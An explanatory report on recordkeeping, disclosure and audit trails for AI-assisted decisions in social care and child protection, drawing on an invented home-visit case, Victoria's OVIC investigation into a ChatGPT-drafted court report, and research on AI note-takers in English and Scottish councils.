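# Disclosure and audit trails for AI-assisted decisions in human services

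## What must be recorded for an AI-assisted decision to be explained later

Human services support people in need through, for example, child protection, social care, disability support, counselling and welfare benefits. Their staff make decisions with long-term consequences, such as whether a child stays at home or how many hours of help a disabled person gets each week. Staff have always had to record what they saw and why they decided as they did, and many now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work. If a client later comes to harm, someone has to find out what the AI contributed, what the worker changed and the reasons for the decision. To do this, they need an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what, with which tool and on what material.

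Social Work England, which regulates the profession, surveyed 155 social workers in spring 2025 for *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. It found that 40% had used AI with direction from their employer, and 24% had used generative AI, which produces new text, without any direction. The survey is too small to give a national rate, and the figures are well over a year old. The undirected use still matters here because a worker who pastes case material into a public chatbot may leave the employer with nothing to examine afterwards.

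### Four ways AI enters a case

Note-taking is the most ordinary way AI assists these decisions. An AI note-taker is software that records or listens to a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note or summary. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are piloting such tools in social care assessments. The software fits its summary of the meeting into a standard template.

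Workers also use AI to draft documents such as letters, care plans and court reports. The prompt is the instructions and material the model receives, including any hidden template the software adds. The output is what the model returns before anyone edits it.

Other tools use data about a person or family to produce a score, a risk band or a place in a queue, which a worker then weighs along with other information.

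Tools that set eligibility, funding or hours of support are the closest to the decision. In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person using a structured questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels for care at home. The levels run from about 10,700 to 78,100 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, so a difference of one level can be worth thousands. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based. It is much simpler than a language model, but a family trying to find out why the funding was low has the same problem with either.

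Even AI note-taking can affect a decision. Ferguson and Leedham (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence* that social workers move a case forward through their choice of words and the points they emphasise or play down, and a machine summary involves the same choices. In research that Sam Rickman led at the London School of Economics, AI-generated summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Similar needs in women were more likely to be left out or described in milder terms. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* adds that it remains unclear which models councils use, so a woman with a small care package cannot easily find out whether the result applies to her own file.

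AI software can also hallucinate, meaning that it presents content as fact although nothing in its source material supports it. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, a social worker describes a transcription tool that recorded suicidal ideation when the client had never mentioned it. The worker caught the entry when checking the record. If it had stayed in the file, it would have looked like any other observation, and a colleague deciding on care or risk six months later would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

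### One home visit, from conversation to decision

An invented case makes the chain easier to follow. In March a social worker from an English council visits Ruth, who is 81 and lives alone. An AI note-taker runs on the worker's phone. Ruth says that she gets up the stairs all right when her daughter is there, and that her daughter comes on Tuesdays and Fridays. The transcript has this correctly. The AI summary has "manages stairs; daughter supportive". That evening the worker corrects the name of a medicine, deletes a line about the neighbour's dog and signs off the note. (Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named worker accepts a document or decision as their own.)

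In August a different staff member, who has never met Ruth, carries out a needs assessment by telephone. The call is short, and the assessor takes the mobility answers from the March note, which lists Ruth as independent on stairs. A calculation tool suggests seven hours of home care a week, and a manager approves them. In October Ruth falls on the stairs and breaks her hip.

| Step | Record that could exist | Question it would answer |
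|---|---|---|
| Conversation | What the worker told Ruth about the tool, and her reply | Did Ruth know that software was recording her? |
| Audio | The recording, with date and time | What did Ruth say about the stairs? |
| Transcript | The full machine transcript | Did the software mishear her? |
| AI summary | The unedited output, with product, version and prompt | Did the software leave out the daughter's part? |
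| Edited note | Every change between output and signed note; name and time of sign-off | What did the worker correct, and what did the worker let stand? |
| Assessment | The source of each answer | Did "independent" come from Ruth in August or from the March note? |
| Calculation | Answers entered, rules in force that day, hours suggested | Would a different answer on stairs have produced more hours? |
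| Decision | The manager's reasons, and the documents the manager opened | Why seven hours? |

The mistake happened between the transcript and the summary, so an investigator needs both to see it. With only the signed note, the error looks like the social worker's, because theirs is the only name on it. With the audio and the signed note but not the software's unedited output, the investigator can tell that the note is wrong, but not whether the software or the worker left out the daughter. Running the March recording through the tool again in October won't help much, because the supplier may have changed the model or the template, and a language model can word its summary differently on two runs of the same version.

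The saved edits are less informative. The worker corrected a medicine, so the worker evidently read at least part of the draft. Only the worker can say whether they compared the line about stairs with what Ruth had said.

Ordinary records are likely to be weakest for August. The case system will probably hold the assessor's answers and the time of each entry, but it may not show where the answers came from. TechTarget, a trade publisher, distinguishes a record of events (who acted, when, whether someone approved) from a decision trail, which also covers what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, rejected or edited. Its main example is hiring software, but the distinction applies well here. An entry such as "assessment completed, 14:10" can be accurate without showing how Ruth came to be recorded as independent on the stairs.

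### Disclosure, logs, reasons and explanations of a model

People who call for transparency about AI may want any of four different things, and an organisation can provide one of them in full without providing any of the others.

Disclosure means telling a client, a court or the public that staff used AI and for what. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, says patients want to know when AI is in use and who is accountable if things go wrong. Suppose the social worker did tell Ruth in March that an app would take the notes, and Ruth agreed. Her daughter would still learn nothing from this about the stairs. Ruth may also not have understood that a summary of the chat would help to set her hours in August.

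A log is the set of entries a computer system writes automatically as people use it. Ruth's log might record that the worker opened the draft at 18:42 and signed it off at 18:46, along with the tool's version number. An investigator may think four minutes was quick. The log contains no reason for choosing seven hours, because the software had none to record.

Reasons for decision are the human decision-maker's own account of why they made the decision. The value of these reasons depends on when that person writes them. An Australian case from before the current wave of AI shows the danger of writing them late. A computer error had affected at least 47,488 child support assessments, and the agency responsible, Services Australia, chose to leave 15,803 of the cases alone. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked why, the agency lacked records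 from the time. The Canberra Times' *The big lessons Services Australia learned* reports that the agency then offered reasons that the actual decision-maker had never considered. Even prompt and honest reasons can fail to reveal the source of an error. Ruth's manager might have written on the day that Ruth was independent on the stairs and had a supportive daughter. That would be a faithful account of the manager's thinking, but it would repeat the error without showing where it began.

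An explanation of a model's rules, its training and what tends to change its results describes the system in general, and may not explain one person's case. Australia's aged care algorithm is an example. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describes a process in which an assessment delegate makes the classification decision using the algorithm and the information in the tool. But in October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department had published information about the algorithm earlier that month, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce results from it, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for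 Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Even with a complete account of the rules, a family would still need the answers that the assessor entered for their relative.

A general explanation may not be available for a language model. The model will explain itself if asked, but that explanation is simply more output and may not match what produced the answer. In Ruth's case, the transcript and the unedited summary are enough to show that the model left out the daughter, even if nobody knows why.

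### Who asks questions afterwards

Ruth and her daughter come first. They need the note, the transcript if it survives, and reasons they can understand and dispute. According to Professional Social Work, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, observed that people use social work records to make sense of events in their lives and to seek redress. To get an error in the record corrected, a client must first find it. By April 2026, about 800 older people in Australia had asked for a review of their assessment, often without knowing the reasoning behind their score.

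If the council rejects her complaint, the daughter can go to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates English councils. The Ombudsman's *Essex County Council (25 010 580)* restates the rule that it looks for fault in how an organisation made its decision and cannot question the outcome if there was none. The daughter therefore needs to do more than argue that seven hours were too few. She may succeed if she can show that the assessor copied a crucial answer from an old summary without asking Ruth, which requires a record of where the answer came from.

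A court hearing a negligence claim asks whether staff met the standard of their profession. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, addressed harms from AI in 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the established Bolam test still applies in clinical cases. Under that test, the court considers, roughly, whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted what the defendant did. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects claimants to pursue the organisation that provided the care far more often than the software's developer. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* therefore advises organisations to record which tools and versions were in use at a given time,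 how staff considered the outputs, and any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. Ruth's council is not an NHS body, but its lawyers would want the same records. They would also want the records to be tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect later changes or deletions, because an edit history that staff could have altered after the fall will not persuade the other side.

If Ruth dies of her injury, there may be an inquest, a coroner's public inquiry into who died and how, when and where. In *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (13 November 2026), the law firm Weightmans warns that a health care provider may have to do more than establish that staff used a certain technology. It may also have to identify the product, the version running at the time and what influence it had on later decisions, possibly years after the event. For AI note-takers, the firm expects coroners to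 look beyond the finished record and examine how the software generated the information, what human review took place and whether anything went missing before sign-off.

A council can look up the product and version if someone kept a list. The tool's influence on the decision is much harder to establish because no system logs it. An investigator has to infer it from the differences between the output and the signed note, from the source of the August answers, and from asking the people involved while they still remember. Weightmans also recommends that providers keep risk assessments, training materials and monitoring records, which bear on what the organisation knew about the tool's weaknesses. All of this is a forecast by lawyers who advise providers. In November 2026 the firm still described coroners' decisions involving AI concerns as likely to start appearing.

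*AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), by another law firm, Hill Dickinson, raises the problem of finding a witness who can speak for an AI system. It cautions that even if everyone cooperates fully, there may be no straightforward account of how the system reached a conclusion. Coroners may need an expert to interpret the output. A jury can at least read a saved transcript alongside a saved summary without an expert's help.

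Agencies also use these records in case reviews, which they hold to learn from serious incidents. Reviewers would want to know whether the March version of the template dropped conditions from other people's notes, so they need records that staff can search across cases by version. The review's report may not meet the coroner's needs. Browne Jacobson's *Patient safety incident response framework* reports that, under the NHS's current framework for patient safety incidents, reviews no longer routinely set out what caused a death, and organisations must keep evidence-gathering for the review separate from evidence-gathering for the inquest.

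Finally, the professional regulator looks at the individual worker. Bromley Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of procedures for its adult social care staff, notes that no statutory guidance covers AI in this field but that social workers must still keep clear, accurate records of how they make decisions. A regulator considering whether the March worker was fit to practise would want the edit history. To be fair to the worker, it would also want to see what the employer had taught them about checking drafts and how much time they were given to do it. Social Work England found that it is not always clear whether responsibility for AI output lies with the social worker, the line manager or the software's makers.

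### The price of recording too little, and too much

Australia's robodebt scheme is a large-scale example of recording too little. From 2016, an automated system took the annual income people had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared it with what they had declared to the welfare agency. It raised debts wherever the two disagreed. The government paused the automated matching in November 2019 and later accepted that averaging was not a sufficient legal basis for a debt. Although the averaging was simple and well understood, the agency had no reliable marker on people's records to show how it had calculated each debt. Staff had to sort the debts by hand, and for months the agency kept collecting money it knew it probably had no right to, according to ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time*. A total of 507,000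 debts turned out to rely on averaging.

Recording too much takes up staff time and puts privacy at risk. According to daily logs cited by Ferguson and Leedham, social workers already spend most of their working hours writing, and every extra box to fill in leaves less time for visits. Recordings also accumulate, and they contain private information. The audio from Ruth's living room would include her medical history, her daughter's movements and anything the neighbour said at the door. Loughborough University's *AI transcription tools* warns that a service may store such material outside the UK or use it to train its own models, and that the people who made the recording may lose control of it altogether.

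Some items in the table above take more work to record than others, and some are more intrusive. Software can store the version number, the unedited output and the time of sign-off without any effort from the worker. The worker has to spend time writing the reasons for each decision, and no one else can write them. Audio takes almost no time to record but is the most intrusive item in the file, so its retention period (how long an organisation must or may keep a record) is especially important. Suppose Ruth's council deletes audio and transcripts after 30 days. In October, the summary and the signed note remain, and an investigator can establish that the worker did not remove the condition about the daughter, because it was already missing from the draft. But if Ruth says she mentioned it, the investigator can no longer check. Keeping the transcript until after the August decision and the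 time allowed for challenging it would allow that check, but the council would then hold a verbatim record of a private conversation for most of a year.

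## A child protection report drafted with ChatGPT in Victoria, Australia

In 2023, a child protection department in the Australian state of Victoria faced questions similar to those Ruth's council faced, but unlike the council, it had no AI records to keep or delete. One of its workers had drafted a court report with ChatGPT, a public chatbot whose records the department could not open. The main account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published in September 2024.

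### The court report and the doll

The case concerned a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offences, none against the child. Staff of the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing investigated within days and judged the child at unacceptable risk. They applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. To get a long-term order, the department needed a Protection Application Report, in which a worker sets out the events, the family's strengths, the risks to the child and a recommendation. The court uses the report to decide whether the child needs protection and what kind.

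The worker drafted the report with ChatGPT in or around September 2023. One passage described the father using the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage listed the doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to support the child's development. The report also referred to the parents' behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and credited them with care and support. The department was trying to show the court why the child was at risk, but the report made the home look safer than staff believed it was.

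The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it. The lawyer found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, suspected ChatGPT, and alerted the local child protection office. After interviewing the worker and colleagues, the department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and file a replacement. It also told the people affected and, in December 2023, notified OVIC. The mother, the father and the child's carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned where their information had gone. The faulty report did not change any of the department's or the court's decisions about the child.

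Both descriptions of the doll were in the same document, so the manager could have caught the contradiction without knowing anything about AI. The sign-off shows that the manager accepted the report, but not how closely the manager read it or whether the manager knew that the worker used ChatGPT, which was common knowledge in the team according to the department's interviews. The lawyer had to guess from the prose that AI had helped to write the report, so the report evidently carried no note about it.

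### Piecing it together without the prompts

Investigators then had to try to reconstruct, from the records, what the AI had contributed and how staff had reached the decision. The department's web logs could show which staff had opened the ChatGPT site on a work device, but not what they typed or what ChatGPT replied. Those exchanges are stored in the user's own ChatGPT account, which the employer can't open even if the user logged in from an office computer. The worker's account may therefore have held a full record of the drafting for a time. OVIC mentions no attempt to get it from the worker or from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The worker resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

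Web logs are reliable evidence that someone visited a site but weak evidence of anything else. A person may open ChatGPT out of curiosity and close it again. Someone who drafts a report on a personal phone at home won't appear in the logs.

The best evidence that the worker had used ChatGPT was the worker's own admission. In the department's interview, the worker said it saved time and made the writing look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into paragraphs. The worker also admitted using it for entries in the client database, letters to clients and two court reports. Such an admission is unlikely to be false, but it may well understate the extent of use. The worker described about a month of regular use before the incident, while team members interviewed put it at three or four months, possibly longer. The worker's colleagues also had reasons to be careful about what they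 said, and none admitted to using ChatGPT.

It was harder to establish whether the worker had entered personal information into ChatGPT. The worker denied it and said they had removed names and identifying details. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use ChatGPT, which is evidence of a habit but doesn't prove what happened with this report. OVIC also noted that the passages that looked machine-written were full of names and other personal details. It reasoned that someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove these and put them back afterwards, and that someone who had missed the contradiction about the doll was probably not taking that much care. OVIC concluded that, "on the balance of probabilities" (more likely than not), the worker had entered personal information, including names.

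The conclusion is reasonable, but the colleagues' account supports it better than the point about saving time does, because a find-and-replace command can swap a name for a placeholder in seconds. OVIC also points out that other details can identify a person even after names are removed. An account of a young child, two parents charged with sexual offences and a doll might well identify the family to anyone who knew a little about them. OVIC did not need to decide whether removing the names would have been enough, because it found that the worker had entered them.

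No one could establish which words came from ChatGPT and which from the worker. OVIC considered the passage about the doll so inappropriate that a human practitioner could not reasonably have written it. It thought the worker had probably entered case information and ChatGPT had failed to account for the context. But the worker may instead have typed a dot point such as "has suitable toys" under a heading for family strengths, and ChatGPT may have turned it into a polished sentence. In that case, the worker made the error of judgement and ChatGPT only made it sound convincing. The saved prompt would show which of these happened. The difference matters for what the department should do next, because better training might prevent a worker's error of judgement but would do less to prevent ChatGPT's errors about context.

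Neither version involves a hallucination in the strict sense, because the doll existed and the child had it. A manager who checked the draft only for invented facts would have approved the passage.

### Judging a document by its style

The lawyer first became suspicious because of the writing, and the department later used writing style as a test for AI use. Its staff said the court report had elaborate sentences with unusual linking words, and that some sentences made no sense. They also noted some American spelling, an overly positive tone, and analysis that was in places too simple for the harm it described. These features stood out because the department's guide to writing court reports calls for clear and concise prose.

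Senior child protection staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. They found 100 with indicators that somemight have used ChatGPT for documents such as court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments. The reviewers were also looking for poor practice, because the department had separate concerns about how thoroughly the unit assessed risk, and this made it much harder to identify ChatGPT use. They told OVIC they often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from a worker doing the job badly, and different reviewers sometimes reached different conclusions.

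OVIC's published examples vary considerably in strength as evidence of ChatGPT use. One describes a family home with "trash cans", a musty "odor" and "organizing" that had become less of a priority. An Australian social worker is unlikely to write "trash cans", although a spellchecker set to American English could have produced the other two spellings. Another example reports that a mother described a positive co-parenting relationship and promised to watch the children's behaviour closely. The reviewers classed this as sophisticated language, but many social workers write like that unaided.

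For the family in the first example, whether the details are true may matter more than who wrote them. The passage mentions empty pizza boxes and mildew on the bathroom walls, which either the worker saw or the software made up to fill out a description of a messy house. Nobody can tell which from the style, but handwritten notes or photographs from the visit might settle it.

Very different levels of ChatGPT use could produce the reviewers' total of 100, as two invented examples show. Suppose staff had used ChatGPT in 40 of the 796 cases. If the reviewers spotted 32 of those and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 756 (9%), they would reach 100, and about two-thirds of their suspicions would be false. If staff had instead used it in 200 cases and the reviewers spotted half of them with no false positives, the total would also be 100.

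OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nothing the unit wrote before then can contain its text. The department could have mixed these older documents into the review, unlabelled, to measure how often reviewers wrongly flagged human writing. OVIC mentions no such test. Without one, a worker who writes elaborate prose or learned American spelling at school has no good answer to the accusation, because they can't produce a record of not having used a chatbot.

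The test can also miss actual AI use, and it has probably become less sensitive since 2023. These clues came from an early chatbot, used by someone who seems to have made little effort to disguise its style. A worker who asks a current model for short sentences and Australian spelling would leave few of them.

OVIC looked at nine samples from the 100 cases and thought they suggested that staff had used ChatGPT in more documents than the one court report, probably entering personal information. The department's reviewers found that none of the other suspected uses had the same potential to distort a risk assessment, and OVIC agreed about the nine it saw. The figure of 100 doesn't show how many workers were involved. It also can't be generalised to the rest of the department, because the reviewers chose a unit that was already under suspicion.

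### The 900 visitors

The department then checked its web logs for other staff and found that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT site on a work device between July and December 2023. The count covers the whole department, which also deals with housing and disability, and it treats a single visit the same as daily use. It leaves out personal phones and every other chatbot. Still, it shows that ordinary staff could open ChatGPT at work and that many were at least curious about it, while the department had almost no idea what they were doing with it.

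In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed these employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, mentioning translation, looking for resources, study, writing documents and a small program for Outlook. Because only about 1% responded, we can learn almost nothing from their answers about the other 890 or so people. Anyone who had pasted in a client's file also had an obvious reason not to reply.

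### The breaches and the six required actions

OVIC made its formal findings against the department, not the worker. Victoria's privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate (Information Privacy Principle 3.1) and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure (Principle 4.1). OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both principles. The department pointed to its policy on acceptable use of technology, its online privacy training, its code of conduct and three sessions for managers in May 2023 that mentioned the risks of generative AI. But it had given ordinary staff no rules or training on generative AI tools and had not restricted access to them.

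The department issued specific guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, about a month after the worker drafted the report. The guidance warned staff not to enter client information or use the tools for child protection queries. It also told them to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves, which in OVIC's view weakened the warning. Two lunchtime sessions on AI drew 550 and 500 staff, but they dealt mainly with phishing and hackers.

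OVIC's compliance notice, which it served on 3 September 2024, required the department to:

1. direct child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for official work, by 24 September 2024 (after a one-week extension);
2. block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026, with an exception for AI features inside common search engines;
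3. scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block those too;
4. prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside office software;
5. notify OVIC as it put each of these measures in place;
6. report on how well they were working in March and September of 2025 and 2026.

Ignoring such a notice is a criminal offence. The list includes Copilot, even though an organisation can run it within its own secure systems. OVIC was worried about unreliable drafting as well as about sending data to an outside company.

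None of the six actions requires the department to keep prompts or outputs. The duty to document the use of AI comes from recordkeeping policy. Public Record Office Victoria's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Recordkeeping* (2024), dated five months after the incident, classes content that staff create with AI as a public record. Under this policy, public bodies should document, as far as practical, which technology they used, for what, how and why, but a department can't do this for a chatbot session it doesn't know about.

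The department's secretary accepted both breaches and promised all reasonable efforts to carry out the required actions, but disputed the facts. The secretary called the case an isolated incident, said that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered personal information, and claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC answered that it had found this in the court report. The two sides applied different standards of proof to the question of personal information. OVIC only needed to find that the worker had more likely than not entered it, and the department was right that no one could be certain. A saved prompt would have shown what the worker entered.

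The reply also overstated the results of the wider review. It said OVIC had confirmed that possible ChatGPT use in the unit's other cases had not affected any decisions. The paragraph it cited gives only the reviewers' narrower opinion that none of those cases had the same potential impact on the assessment of risk.

### A ban, or an approved tool with logs

The doll example provides the best argument for a ban. An approved tool in a secure system would have kept the family's details away from OpenAI, and a log of the prompt and output would have made the reconstruction easy, but the false reassurance about the parents could still have reached the court. A log helps people explain an error after it has happened, which may be too late in child protection. The department conceded in its reply that insufficiently checked output puts accuracy at risk even when the tool is secure and approved.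 OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) gives an invented example of the same problem, in which an officer uses an approved tool to cut a 20-page complaint to two pages and the summary plays down the harm. The complainant had asked for $20,000, and the department that receives the summary offers $1,000.

A ban is also easy for staff to follow. New Zealand's Corrections department has more complicated rules. It blocks public chatbots but has let staff use the free version of Copilot since November 2025, provided they don't enter personal information or use it for reports that contain any. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'*, a small number of staff broke the rules. RNZ, the public broadcaster, understood that some had drafted formal reports with AI, including reports about extended supervision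 orders.

The argument for an approved tool is that a ban may only move the problem somewhere less visible. The Victorian worker wanted to save time, and blocking a website does not reduce the workload. Staff who still want to use a chatbot can do so on a personal phone, which leaves the employer without even a web log. In the New Zealand system, managers can search and export every prompt. The newspaper does not explain how Corrections discovered the misuse, but once it had, investigators could in principle read what staff had typed, which OVIC could not do in the Victorian case.

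Staff also need a tool they can use for real work, or they may ignore it. Australia's federal Attorney-General's Department first allowed AI only with public information, and one of its officials said most staff lost interest because they couldn't use their own data. iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM* reports that the department now runs two tools in cloud systems it controls and records where and how staff use them. The official was describing the department's own project at a Google event, and its staff do not decide whether children stay with their parents. Still, the account fits the low uptake in New Zealand, where about 30% of Corrections staff had tried a tool they could not use on case material.

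Buying an approved tool does not by itself produce a usable audit trail. The National Archives of Australia warns in *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* that AI systems are generally poor at managing records. The Archives leaves agencies to decide, based on risk, which prompts, inputs and outputs to keep. OVIC notes in its 2026 guidance that agencies can't count on re-running a prompt to recover an output they didn't keep. The saved material would be a second copy of some of the most private information the department holds, and someone would need time to check it.

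On balance, the Victorian case supports keeping AI out of the analysis of risk to a child, whatever the tool, but it does not support banning every use. An approved tool that saves its prompts could help with translation or routine letters, and it would give staff an alternative to using AI on their own phones. If someone used it for a risk assessment anyway, there would be a record. OVIC accepted that some uses might carry less risk and allowed the department to apply for changes to the notice if it had verifiable evidence of better controls.

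### Telling the court and the family

Judges and parents need a disclosure rule to learn that AI helped write a report, because neither a ban nor a log notifies them, and the wording of that rule matters. Australia's federal Department of Finance requires staff to disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations. It exempts routine drafting that a staff member reviews and approves, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The Victorian worker could have claimed that exemption in good faith, having seen ChatGPT as a way of turning dot points into paragraphs, claimed to have checked the results, and had a manager's approval. Ireland's children's minister described a simpler rule in The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI, but one clear red line has been* (2026), under which departmental staff must disclose any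 use of AI to generate content. If the worker had followed that rule, the court report's use of ChatGPT would have been disclosed. Australia's federal disclosure rule of December 2026 would not have covered the report, because Victorian departments come under the state's own privacy law.

The parents in this case eventually found out, but OVIC does not mention any notice to the families in the other 100 cases. A parent who suspected something could request the file under freedom of information law, but might wait a long time. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) counts 81 complaint cases in the first half of 2025 in which the department missed the legal deadline, taking an average of 335 days to decide. The file would contain the finished documents, but not the prompts or unedited output.

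### After the block expired

The blocking requirement ran out on 5 November 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. In August 2026, OVIC's web page for the investigation still had its September 2024 text, with no mention of an extension or an early change. This is weak evidence that there was neither, since OVIC may not have updated the page.

Victorian public bodies are still covered by OVIC's general guidance. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells them to keep personal information out of public chatbots and not to use these tools for assessments or decisions that may affect people. If personal information does go in, they should notify OVIC. For approved tools, OVIC asks for a separate privacy assessment of each use and accepts that some high-risk functions or units may be unsuitable. A child protection worker who pasted a case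 into ChatGPT today would therefore still be going against OVIC's guidance, even if the website wasn't blocked. But in 2024 OVIC had concluded that guidance and policy alone could not manage the risk in child protection.

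## AI note-takers in English and Scottish social work

The Victorian department never saw what its worker had typed into ChatGPT, because the exchange was in the worker's own account. Many British councils have bought AI note-takers for their social workers, so the recording, transcript and unedited draft are kept in a system the council pays for. An investigator can ask for this material until the supplier deletes it, after a period the council chooses, but the finished note may stay on the client's file for most of a lifetime.

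The tools have spread fast. Ferguson and Leedham cite research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found 85 local authorities using them in social care. Scotland has 32 councils, and in February 2026 Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, guessed that at least 25 of them had a tool of this kind. Morgan was speaking at a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, alongside Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the Institute's study. (CELCIS is a Scottish centre that works to improve children's care.)

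### From a conversation to the case file

Dumfries and Galloway uses Magic Notes, made by Beam. On a home visit, the worker sets a phone on the table and records the conversation. The software transcribes the speech. The worker then picks a template, such as a case note or a supervision record, and a language model writes a note to fit it. The worker edits the note and copies it by hand into Mosaic, the council's case system. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and the records an investigator needs to find them differ by step.

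The sound may be poor. Bruff's interviewees had trouble in hospitals and with large families who shouted over one another. If a client objects to the phone, some workers don't record the conversation and instead dictate their recollections to the tool in the car afterwards. That audio is a useful record of what the worker remembered, but it can't prove what the client said. On the file, the two kinds of note would look the same unless the worker labelled them.

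Parker (2025) explains in *Transcribing trust* that speech recognition has become much more accurate now that it runs on foundation models, which learn from huge amounts of general data. Bruff points to academic evidence that it still works less well for speakers with certain accents or speech impediments, and for some whose first language isn't English. If a transcript drops the "not" from "I'm not managing", the sentence still reads naturally, so only the audio would reveal the mistake.

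Much of what the note contains depends on the template. Morgan says the general meeting template will keep talk about the weather and whether Liverpool won at the weekend, while the formal supervision template drops it. For its case notes, the council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good recording to work from. The same transcript can therefore produce rather different notes, and anyone trying to explain an omission has to know which template the worker picked. In Ruth's case, the note might have left out the daughter's help on the stairs simply because the template had no place for help from relatives.

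When the model writes the summary, it can invent things, leave things out or focus on the wrong subject. Interviewees told the Institute's researchers about drafts that covered the weather or someone's pets at length, when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. A model may also draw a conclusion that nobody voiced. Software suppliers and council staff raised inference, among other concerns, in summer 2026 in discussions for SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026). If a client says she hasn't been sleeping and the note has "low mood", the transcript will show what she said and what the software added.

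Workers can also ask for a rewrite, perhaps in a warmer tone or a shorter form. In one case in the Institute's study, the software inserted new words when it redrafted a text. Such errors are easy to miss because a worker who has carefully checked the first draft has less reason to read the second closely. If the system saves only the last draft, an investigator may wrongly attribute a phrase added in the rewrite to the original summary or to the worker.

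Morgan likens Magic Notes to "a Dictaphone and a typist". The comparison helps explain the tool to a family, but it leaves out the summary. A worker who dictates a note has already decided what goes in it, and the typist only types it. Magic Notes makes a first selection itself, and Morgan's example of the football scores shows how much that selection can vary. Jed Meers, a law lecturer who spoke at the same webinar, liked the comparison but thought it held only if the tool did no more than a Dictaphone.

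Staff copy the note across by hand because Morgan wants a member of staff to take responsibility for the record, and would refuse any version of Magic Notes that could write straight into Mosaic. Some other councils are considering automating the transfer. Manual copying makes the worker pause, but it transfers only the text, which appears in Mosaic under the worker's name. The template, the software version and the unedited draft stay on the supplier's servers unless someone adds them. A council could keep both the manual check and the unedited draft if the software filed the draft as an attachment and left the worker to enter and sign off the note.

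### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

The Institute published its study, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. The fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. The researchers held 39 interviews, most of them with social workers who had used the tools and the rest with managers who buy or evaluate them and with outside experts.

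Almost all the social workers reported benefits. Some had stopped working in the evenings for the first time in years, and many felt more present in conversations when they weren't typing. But even the enthusiasts had seen errors. The invented reference to suicidal ideation described earlier comes from this study, and Bruff confirms that the worker removed it before the note reached the council's system. Ferguson and Leedham write that such warnings have appeared in official records, which goes further than this worker's account.

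Lesser mistakes did get through. One social worker, quoted in Professional Social Work, told the researchers that notes on a child's file had included wrong names, or someone talking about their cat, because a colleague had not proofread them properly. A wrong name may be serious, because a reader could attribute one sibling's disclosure to another or conclude that the whole entry belongs to a different family.

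The interviewees differed widely in how they checked the drafts. Some went through them line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the note into the system. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour's visit yields a transcript of roughly 9,000 words, which takes about 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In two minutes a worker can read about 500 words, which is only enough for the summary, and so has to check it against memory. The worker will probably notice an invented suicide risk but may not notice that a clause about a daughter on the stairs is missing, particularly after making three more visits.

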